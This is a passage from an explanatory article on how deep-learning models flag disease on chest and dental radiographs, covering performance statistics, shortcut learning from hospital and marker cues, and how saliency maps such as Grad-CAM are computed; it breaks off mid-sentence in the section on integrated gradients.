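# Explainability and opacity of deep-learning imaging models in radiology and dentistry: what clinicians can and cannot verify

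## What does a deep-learning model do with a radiograph, and what does the clinician see?

Deep-learning models are computer programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In radiology and dentistry, they mark possible disease on images, such as a nodule in the lung or decay between two teeth, and the radiologist or dentist still makes the diagnosis. The models don't give reasons that a clinician could check, so people call them opaque, or "black boxes". Research on explainability tries to supply those reasons, most often as a colored overlay on the image. Whether the overlay helps depends on what the model computes and how much of that computation the clinician can see.

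### The images

A chest radiograph is a flat X-ray image of the lungs, heart and chest wall, and finding lung nodules on it is a typical task for software. Dental radiographs are more varied. *Development and Validation of AI System for Tooth Detection and Diagnosis* (van Nistelrooij, Jurkáček and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bitewing shows the crowns of the back teeth and that dentists mostly use it to diagnose caries (tooth decay). A periapical radiograph also shows the roots, so it can show a periapical lesion, an area of bone loss around the root tip that appears as a dark patch (a radiolucency).

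A panoramic radiograph shows both jaws in one picture, at lower resolution than an intraoral radiograph. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a program from the dental software company Pearl that marks caries, periapical radiolucencies and impacted third molars on panoramic radiographs. Cone-beam CT (CBCT) produces a three-dimensional volume of the teeth and jaws. Diagnocat, which the FDA has also cleared, examines this volume tooth by tooth and marks suspected periapical radiolucencies. Intraoral photographs are ordinary color pictures of the mouth. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, several of which involved finding caries on these photographs.

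### From pixels to a flag

The system that van Nistelrooij and colleagues built at Radboud University Medical Center, for example, processes a bitewing in steps that are easy to separate. A first model classifies the image as intraoral rather than panoramic. A second model draws a box around each tooth and numbers it. The software then crops each tooth and passes the crop to ten classifiers, one per finding. The caries classifier is a convolutional network, a type of model used in much of the work on medical images.

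The computer stores the crop as a grid of numbers, low for dark pixels and high for bright ones. The network passes a filter, a small grid of weights that is often three by three, over these numbers. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results. If the three columns of a filter hold −1, 0 and 1, the sum is zero over even enamel, where every pixel is 200. Over an edge where the left column is 80 and the right column is 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 80) = 360. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image goes from dark to bright from left to right.

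The first layer has dozens of such filters, each with its own feature map. Filters in the next layer run over all of those maps at once, so they respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those combinations. Between layers, the network shrinks the maps. Classically, it does this by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block; many newer networks instead move the filter two pixels at a time. After the width and height have been halved five times, a 512 by 512 pixel crop has become a set of 16 by 16 maps. Each cell in these last maps covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value usually depends on a much larger part of the image.

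At the end, the network typically averages each of the last maps into a single number. It multiplies each average *a* by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and arrives at the class score, or logit:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

A standard formula, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the class score *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. A class score of 1.2 becomes 0.77, and a class score of −0.4 becomes 0.40. The software then reports the finding if the probability is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only the tooth with a probability of 0.77. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes it flag both teeth, without any change to the network.

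The final step of the Radboud system also uses the tooth's position in the jaw, an input that no overlay on the image could display. The caries score can therefore depend on which tooth it is as well as on how the tooth looks.

The filter weights start out random. During training, the software compares the network's probability with the label for each example and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In the Radboud project, ten clinicians labelled 59,810 teeth, with at least three of them assessing each tooth, and a statistical model combined their opinions into a score between 0 and 1. For caries, the classifier therefore received a crop and a score, with no information about where in the crop the decay was or why the clinicians had called it decay. Any pattern that correlates with the label, including a shortcut, lowers the training error. A shortcut is a feature that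 accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it.

Other models differ mostly in the form of their output, but they all still rely on scores and thresholds. A classifier gives one score per finding for the whole image or crop. A detector gives boxes, each with a label and a score. A segmentation model computes a score for every pixel, and the pixels above the threshold form an outline. A 3D network can produce any of these outputs from a CT or CBCT volume, using small cube-shaped filters. A vision transformer differs in its intermediate computation. It cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates the numbers for each patch with a weighted mixture of the numbers from other patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other early on. The Radboud tooth detector contains a transformer of this kind.

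### What reaches the screen

The clinician sees very little of this computation. One example is ChestView US, a program for chest radiographs that the FDA has cleared. According to the public summary, which the program's maker, Gleamer, wrote (FDA, 2025), the program returns a copy of the radiograph with boxes on it and a list of findings above. Each box carries one of four broad labels: nodule, consolidation, pleural space abnormality, or mediastinum/hila abnormality. Gleamer developed "pleural space abnormality" from images of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung), so the reader has to work out which of the two the box refers to.

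The reader sees a dotted or solid box, not the class score. A dotted box means the model's confidence is above only the lower of two thresholds, and a solid box means it is above both. In Gleamer's test on 3,884 cases, the model at the lower threshold flagged a nodule in 82.9% of the exams that had one and correctly flagged none in 95.6% of those that did not. At the higher threshold, these figures were 48.2% and 99.4%. So out of 100 patients with a nodule, about 48 would get a solid box, 35 a dotted one, and 17 no nodule box.

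Dental products often draw outlines instead. The FDA (2023) cleared Overjet Caries Assist for bitewing and periapical radiographs. One module finds and numbers the teeth, three segmentation models together mark suspected caries, and a last step assigns each lesion to the tooth it overlaps. The dentist sees an outline or a filled shape on the radiograph and can hide or edit it.

Other displays include notifications to staff about a whole case, which come from triage software such as SmartChest. FDA describes SmartChest as analyzing chest radiographs for suspected pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Fujifilm's program for lung nodules on chest CT, which FDA (2026) cleared in May, shows a box with optional measurements, and a contour appears when the user moves the mouse over the box.

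A screen with no marks can mean several things. ChestView US prints "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) when no score passed the threshold, and "OUT OF SCOPE" when it could not process the exam. An unmarked tooth surface in Overjet's program is more ambiguous. The model may have found too little evidence of caries to flag it, or the surface may be in an area where teeth overlap heavily, where Overjet trained the model not to predict caries because false flags are likely.

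A box or outline is a localized output and does not explain why the model flagged the area. Developers trained the model to draw it, using examples on which people had drawn boxes or outlines. The model produces both the location and the label through the same opaque computation. The feature-map cells used to produce a box also depend on pixels outside it, so a wire or a text marker elsewhere on the film could have raised the score. Consistent with this, the US regulation for these products describes devices that direct the clinician's attention to portions of an image and does not mention giving reasons.

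A box is still useful because it narrows the search to a few square centimeters, where the radiologist can look and disagree. With only the label "nodule", they would have to search both lungs.

A colored overlay can also be a localized output. Diagnocat offers "heat mapping" of suspected radiolucencies on CBCT, but according to the summary, the segmentation algorithm produces it. The heat mapping therefore appears to be the output itself, shown in color, rather than a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to an output. The Radboud system does provide saliency maps, made with a method called Grad-CAM. According to van Nistelrooij and colleagues, this is rare on the market, where most commercial dental systems provide no explanation.

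### Counting right and wrong answers

Since clinicians cannot inspect the reasoning, they mostly have to go by the record of right and wrong answers. Caldwell, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module*, tested the Overjet software on bitewings and published the counts. These are the tooth surfaces they assessed for caries that had reached the dentin, the layer under the enamel:

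| | Readers found dentin caries | Readers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the surface | 280 | 15 |
| Software did not flag it | 27 | 754 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased surfaces that the software flags, which was 280 out of 307, or 91%. Specificity is the share of healthy surfaces that it does not flag, which was 754 out of 769, or 98%. The software did worse on early caries, still confined to the enamel, finding 245 of 367 lesions, or 67% (the paper's figure is 69% because it averages over images).

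A dentist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Here 280 of 295 flags (95%) were right, but that figure depends heavily on how common decay is. In this sample, 29% of surfaces had decay. If only 3% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 27 correct flags and 19 false ones per 1,000 surfaces, so about four in ten flags would be wrong.

A tool with high specificity per surface can also produce more false flags per image than the figure suggests. In Overjet's own test for the FDA, specificity was 99.1% on bitewings, but each image had about 22 assessable surfaces, so a dentist could expect roughly one false flag in every five or six images.

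Another common measure, the AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing models but gives little information about performance at the threshold in use. For periapical lesions, the Radboud system had a high AUROC of 0.957 but a sensitivity of 0.54, meaning it missed nearly half of the 96 affected teeth. About half of its flags were false. Three dentists who read the same radiographs had an average sensitivity of 0.85.

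All these numbers need a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether disease is present. In the study by Caldwell and colleagues, it was the reading of a radiology resident and a fourth-year dental student, whom an experienced radiologist had calibrated on five cases. Nobody opened the teeth to check, so the 91% is a rate of agreement with two trainees. It also calls for caution because two authors work for Overjet and the paper's totals do not match (1,604 surfaces in the abstract, 2,145 in the counts). For the FDA, Overjet used the consensus of three dentists, with an oral radiologist settling disagreements, and sensitivity for dentin caries on bitewings was 79.5%. Because the images and possibly the software version also differed, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the reference standard, and neither number is a definitive measure of the product's sensitivity.

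### Four things to check

Suppose the software outlines a dark patch on the back surface of a lower first molar. There are at least four things the dentist might want to verify:

- Whether the decay is there. The dentist can look at the radiograph again, compare it with an older one and examine the tooth, without knowing anything about the model.
- Whether the model relied on the dark patch. The score may have come from the patch, or from the edge of a nearby filling. The outline can't settle this, and a heatmap may not either: Al-Hammad and colleagues warn that a plausible heatmap can make an output look credible without establishing that the highlighted region influenced it.
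- How often the model errs on patients like this one. This is a matter of counts, and the counts have to come from similar patients. On bitewings, Overjet's standalone sensitivity was 79.9% for new caries but 60.9% for secondary caries, which forms next to an existing restoration. For children who still have primary teeth, the company states that it has not established safety and effectiveness.
- Whether the model has erred on this patient. An error rate doesn't tell the dentist which flags are the false ones. A dotted line or a low score is a hint at most.

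A model's finding can be right or wrong whichever part of the radiograph it responds to. It may respond to the edge of a filling and still be right because there happens to be decay beside it. It may also respond to the dark patch a dentist would point to and be wrong, because the neck of a healthy tooth often looks dark on a radiograph. In that second case, even a perfectly accurate heatmap would highlight the patch, although the tooth is sound.

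## Why can nobody read the model's reasons from its weights?

If a dentist asks whether a caries score came from a dark patch or from the edge of a nearby filling, the developer can't find the answer by reading the network's weights. The developer has every weight and can repeat the calculation exactly, but there are too many weights to read. The bigger problem is that the quantities the weights multiply have no names, and training rewards the right label however the network reached it.

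### Weights without names

In older clinical models such as risk scores, each weight multiplies something a doctor can name, like age or blood pressure. Guidelines for these models recommend that researchers list every input and publish the coefficients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that deep learning can't offer this transparency. Their network, a widely used design called DenseNet-121, had 6,963,081 parameters (the weights plus the added constants).

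A standard DenseNet-121 computes its class score from 1,024 averaged feature maps, or units, each multiplied by a weight. A developer could easily print these 1,024 final weights and sort them by size, but that wouldn't help much to explain the score, because nobody assigned a meaning to any of the units.

A simplified network with two units shows why it is hard to work out what the weights mean after training. Suppose unit A rises by 2 when the image contains a dark patch and by 1 when it contains the edge of a filling. Unit B rises by 1 for the patch and by 2 for the edge. If the final layer gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of −1, a patch adds 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 to the class score, and an edge adds 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The score depends only on the patch, even though unit A has a large positive weight and responds to the edges of fillings. If B's weight were +1 and A's weight stayed the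 same, an edge would add 4, nearly as much as the patch's 5.

In this example, the dark patch is spread over both units, and each unit responds to two unrelated things. Real networks spread features over hundreds of units and can encode more features than they have units, so some units have to respond to several features. Most networks also set negative values to zero between layers, so a weight can strongly affect the output for one radiograph and have no effect on the next.

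Training doesn't make the weights easier to interpret, because the usual penalty depends only on the network's output. For an image with the disease, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's probability for the disease. If *p* is 0.77, the penalty is 0.26, whether the network relied on a cloudy area in the lung or a letter in the corner of the film.

### Equal accuracy from different features

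Suppose that in 1,000 chest radiographs, half of them with pneumonia, the presence or absence of a cloudy area in the lung matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. The presence or absence of the word "PORTABLE" on the film also matches it 95% of the time, because the sickest patients get their X-rays in bed. A model that uses the cloudy area and a model that uses the word would each get 950 films right, and would do about equally well on new films from the same hospital. But in a ward where every film comes from a portable machine, the model that uses the word would flag every patient as having pneumonia.

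In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (images set aside from the same source) but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and they then tested all ten copies on photographs from a fifth.

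The AUROCs of the ten copies varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images in the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also found that the calibration of two copies was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A similar experiment with ten skin-condition models gave weaker results. Accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

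These experiments show that the copies process images differently, but they don't identify which features each copy uses. They also suggest that a vendor could retrain a product on the same data and get the same test result, yet change how the software behaves on a particular clinic's equipment.

Some shortcuts improve accuracy on the training source rather than just matching equally good features, so any model that scores as well as possible there has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions.

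### Pneumonia and hospital-specific cues

The best-known cases in radiology date from 2018 to 2022. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three US institutions with very different rates of pneumonia: 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana network. They trained networks on films from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and tested each one on new films from all three institutions. These are the AUROCs:

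| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the researchers pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test films, the network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931, far higher than on each hospital's films alone. Most of the pairs compared in the pooled AUROC consist of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it, so a network can rank them correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking the films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

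So the 0.931 was misleading, and the fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that the network did badly there. It did better than the other two, although all these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at about 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana films. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed little besides the link between hospital and disease.

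Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognize which hospital a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal letters that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right were especially informative. But when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner would not have solved the problem.

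### COVID-19 and text markers

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to find COVID-19 on chest radiographs, often using positive and negative films from different sources. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published studies took their comparison films from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling adults from small children.

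DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this type for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Training is partly random, so following the published directions for one model can produce "a whole range of models", as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of models.

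One dataset combined 112,120 NIH films without COVID-19 with 408 positive films, most of them taken from figures in scientific papers. The other took both positive and negative films from one region of Spain, which should have left fewer differences between the two groups. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 when they tested the networks on new films from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on films from the other dataset. They checked whether simpler networks would do better and whether positive patients whose films showed no disease were the problem, but neither explained the gap.

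In one pair of films, they then swapped the left/right markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without it. The class score of the negative film rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a rise in probability from about one in a million to 50%. The score of the positive film fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps rarely or never changed the scores as much.

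In another film, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive films. The class score rose by about 6.5, although the probability stayed below 1%. These edits are direct evidence that the marker and the shoulders' position affected the output. But they come from individual films and don't show how much each cue contributed across all patients.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that still learned to recognize the source of a film after researchers had removed obvious cues by cropping the images to the lungs and eliminating the large age differences. The paper suggests that patient positioning or the signature of a particular X-ray machine may have been responsible, but doesn't establish which.

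### Recorded race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-ray images, up to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. It stayed high when they tested the chest radiograph networks at other institutions. Radiologists generally believe they cannot see race on these images, though the main results don't include a reader study to confirm this.

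The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Dividing the image into a three-by-three grid and removing any one square made little difference, and one square alone was often nearly as good as the whole image. Some networks still performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. This is probably the clearest demonstration of opacity in the field, because a large team had full access to the networks and still could not identify the feature.

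When Gichoya and colleagues balanced the training data by disease, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Disease patterns may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest, unless balancing left too little data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that the results carried over poorly to another institution. Those networks seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

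Gichoya and colleagues show that a network can learn to recognize race when someone trains it to, so a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut. They also write that diagnostic models appear to use race to produce different results for different groups, but showing that a particular model does this would take a separate test.

### Photographs of the mouth and dental radiographs

Stained teeth are a suspected shortcut in photographs for oral cancer detection. Tobacco and betel quid both stain teeth and cause oral cancer, so staining could easily correlate with the cancer label in training photographs. A network that relied on staining would tend to flag a heavy smoker with healthy tissue and might miss a tumor in someone with white teeth.

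Figueroa and colleagues photographed mouths with a custom mobile device and gave their network boxes around the lesions as well as the diagnoses, according to *Artificial intelligence and the diagnosis of oral cavity cancer* (Mirfendereski, Li and colleagues, 2025). The boxes are meant to direct the network toward the relevant tissue. The idea that stained teeth drive a classification remains a conjecture until researchers test it, for example by digitally whitening the teeth in a photograph and checking whether the score changes.

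The way researchers collect these photographs allows other shortcuts. Mirfendereski and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found only two with external validation. Some studies took photographs from the internet, textbooks or scientific papers. If most of the cancers came from those sources and most of the healthy mouths from a clinic, the data would have the same flaw as the COVID-19 collections. Few datasets included harmless lesions that resemble cancer, such as ulcers from an injury. A network trained only on cancers and normal tissue can score as well in training by detecting anything unusual as by detecting cancer.

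On dental radiographs, there are several plausible candidates, which I list here as conjectures:

- **Restorations.** Dentists often place root fillings in teeth with infected roots, so a network could raise its score for a periapical lesion because it detects the filling. It might then flag a root-filled tooth that has healed and miss a lesion on an untreated one.
- **Sensor type.** If a specialist clinic supplies most of the diseased teeth and uses its own brand of sensor, the sensor's image texture could stand in for the disease.
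- **Exposure.** Settings that differ between clinics could do the same, since they change the brightness and contrast of the whole image.

### How to find a shortcut

Developers usually set aside some of their images for testing. If a marker, scanner or filling is correlated with the disease in the training images, it is also correlated with the disease in the test images, so a model that uses it gets the answer right in both. A larger test set from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated accuracy. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes that many evaluations nevertheless test only on images from the same source.

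External validation can break the link between the shortcut and the disease, and films from other sites exposed the COVID-19 networks. But a drop in performance at a new hospital does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH films and tested it on films from Stanford and Hanoi. Averaged over the findings that NIH shared with each site, AUROC fell from 0.857 on NIH films to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 on NIH films to 0.893 in Hanoi, possibly because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

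At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42.4% to 0.8%, although the network still ranked the films well, with an AUROC above 0.82. The threshold from NIH no longer suited the scores. Chapagai and colleagues did not test for shortcuts, and a shift in scores like this can have other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

Good results at new hospitals can't rule out a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

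Results by subgroup can reveal this. A tester would compare sensitivity for pneumothorax in patients with and without a tube, or for periapical lesions in teeth with and without root fillings. Separate results for NIH and Mount Sinai likewise showed that the 0.931 was inflated. However, subgroups are often small, so a difference may be due to chance.

Altering an image gives the most direct evidence, because only the suspected feature changes. The test needs a control, like the random patches DeGrave and colleagues used, because an edit can also change the score just by making the image look unnatural.

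To test a model with subgroups or altered images, someone must first suspect a particular feature. Heatmaps can suggest candidates, though they have their own limits, and so can looking through the images. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error. They noticed only when they went through the films by hand that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

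## How are heatmaps and similar explanations computed?

To make a heatmap, software gives each part of an image a number and shows the numbers as colors, often from blue for low to red for high. Heatmaps are post hoc explanations, meaning that the software computes them after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to give reasons. Depending on the method, the number can show how much the features in one place added to the class score, how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, or how much the score drops when something covers that part of the image. Two methods can therefore highlight different places on the same radiograph even if both calculations are correct.

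### Class activation maps

Many networks compute the class score from the averages of their last feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that software can also apply the final weights before the averaging, cell by cell. The result is a class activation map, *M*:

*M*(cell) = *w*₁*A*₁(cell) + *w*₂*A*₂(cell) + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ(cell)

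Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the last feature maps and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights for one finding. The heatmap shows how much the features in each cell raised or lowered the class score for that finding.

A network with only two feature maps of two by two cells is enough to see how this works. Suppose that the weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and the bias (the constant *b* in the class score) is −0.5:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
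|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map *A*₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map *A*₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class map, 1.5*A*₁ − 0.5*A*₂ | 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The class score is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. The top left cell is evidence for the finding, and the two bottom cells are weaker evidence against it.

The average of the class map (1) is the class score minus the bias (0.5 + 0.5). This is true for every network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer. If each map has *N* cells, the average of feature map *k* is the sum of its cells divided by *N*, so:

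*z* − *b* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*N*) Σ *A*ₖ(cell) = (1/*N*) Σ [Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(cell)] = (1/*N*) Σ *M*(cell)

The second step only changes the order of the additions. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the identity:

Σ *M*(cell) = *N* × (*z* − *b*)

In the example, 6 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 4, and 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4. Zhou and colleagues add up the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so the values in their map add up to exactly the class score.

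Chapagai and colleagues conclude from this identity that the map is a rearrangement of the score and not an independent measurement. If a network mistakes the crossing of two ribs for a nodule, the features over the crossing raise both the score and the map's values there. A radiologist who sees a flag and then a bright spot in the same place therefore has no additional evidence that the flag is correct.

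Unlike the score, the map shows where the evidence is. A map with a 1 in every cell would give the same score of 0.5 as the map above. So a class map can be useful for showing when most of the evidence came from a corner of the film.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation maps only work for networks with this kind of ending. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of several other networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. The procedure is:

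1. Run the image through the network and choose the output to explain, usually the class score *z* for one finding.
2. For each cell of each feature map in the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient of *z* with respect to that cell.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*N*) Σ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(cell).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative values to zero: *L*(cell) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(cell)).
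5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and color it.

In the two-by-two example, raising one cell of *A*₁ by 1 raises the average by a quarter and the score by 1.5/4 = 0.375, which is the weight for *A*₁. The weight for *A*₂ is −0.125. The weighted sum is 1.5 in the top left cell and −0.25 in each bottom cell, a quarter of the class map. This factor makes no difference once the software has scaled the colors. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight chest radiographs. After they corrected for the number of cells, the results differed by at most 0.000015, while the highest value in the maps was 31.25.

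Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, it displays only the cell that had a 6 and drops the evidence against the finding. If the two bottom cells of *A*₂ held 8 instead of 2, the class score would fall from 0.5 to −1 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.27, but the Grad-CAM map would not change.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other objects, such as a cat when the question is about a dog. On a radiograph, the clinician may want to see the evidence against a finding. Software can show it by reversing the sign of the gradients, a method Selvaraju and colleagues also describe. In the example, the reversed map would highlight the two bottom cells.

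Grad-CAM also runs on networks where the identity does not hold. *A Lightweight and Explainable AI Framework Toward Automated Infraocclusion Detection* (Hatipoglu Palaz, Cege and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to detect primary molars that sit lower than their neighbors on panoramic radiographs. The network turns its last feature maps, which are six by six cells, into one long list of numbers instead of averaging them. It then passes the list through further layers, so the same feature can count differently depending on where it appears.

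Averaging the gradients loses information. Suppose each unit of a feature's activation raises the score by 2 in the top left cell, lowers it by 2 in the bottom right cell, and has no effect elsewhere. The average gradient over the whole map is zero, so Grad-CAM gives this feature no weight, even if it determined the output.

The person who sets up Grad-CAM has to choose a layer and an output to explain. The layer is usually the last convolutional one, because its features are the most specific to a finding and can still be located in the image. Earlier layers give finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these were less specific to the class. The output could be the score for one finding, so a network with 14 findings has 14 different Grad-CAM maps for each radiograph. For a detector, the output could be the score of a single bounding box.

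### From a coarse grid to a smooth overlay

The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained reduces a chest radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to a map of 10 by 10 cells. Software then stretches these 100 values over the image's 102,400 pixels by interpolation, which fills in values between the centers of neighboring cells. The smooth outline of a red area comes from this interpolation, not from a border detected by the network.

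This matters more in dentistry, where the lesions are small. A standard adult bitewing film is about 41 mm wide and 31 mm high. If a developer resizes the whole film to 320 by 320 pixels, each cell of the map covers about 4.1 mm by 3.1 mm. Enamel is only about 1 mm thick where neighboring teeth touch and about 2.5 mm thick at the tips of the cusps, so each cell is larger than the thickness of the enamel. One cell over a contact point could include the enamel of both teeth and some of the dentin behind it. A heatmap this coarse can't show which of the two surfaces has decay, or whether the decay has reached the dentin.

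The true blur is probably worse, since each cell also depends on pixels outside it. Cropping the image reduces the blur. If the developer cuts out a 15 mm square around one tooth and enlarges it to 320 pixels, each cell is 1.5 mm wide.

Another way to get a finer map is to change the network. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the later layers of the GoogLeNet network, so that its maps had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. When allowed five guesses per everyday photograph, the changed network failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, but failed to name it in 13.2%, up from 11.3%.

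The color scale can also change what the clinician sees. Software often stretches the colors so that the highest value in each image is red, however low that value is. In the two-by-two example, if the top left cell of *A*₁ held 0.4 instead of 4, the probability would be 0.30, but the heatmap would still have the same red corner. A fixed scale, where each color always stands for the same contribution to the score, would show the difference.

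Some software also hides values below a cut-off. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the highest value, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. A lower cut-off makes the highlighted area larger even if the model stays the same.

### Input gradients

An older method skips the feature maps and goes straight to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel *x*ᵢ and display its size:

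*M*ᵢ = |∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ|

If a pixel has a value of 0.02 in a gradient saliency map, making that pixel one gray level brighter or darker in the image would change the class score by about 0.02. The map therefore shows which pixels affect the score most when changed slightly. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, and it has the same resolution as the image.

The vertical bars mean that the map ignores the gradient's sign, so it doesn't show whether a darker pixel would raise or lower the score, though a user can choose to keep the sign. A color photograph of the mouth has three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest. For another visualization they use the class score, not the probability, which also makes sense for heatmaps. When the probability is 0.999, even a large change in the score hardly changes the probability,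 so the probability's gradients are close to zero everywhere.

Gradient maps often look speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad, which Hatipoglu Palaz and colleagues used alongside Grad-CAM, reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps. The user chooses how much noise to add and how many copies to make.

A bigger problem is that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, not how much the input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. A caries score could level off in the same way once a patch is dark enough, and the gradient map might then leave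 the most obvious decay unmarked.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, often a completely black one. The software then fades from the baseline to the radiograph in small steps and computes the gradients at each step. For each pixel, it averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline:

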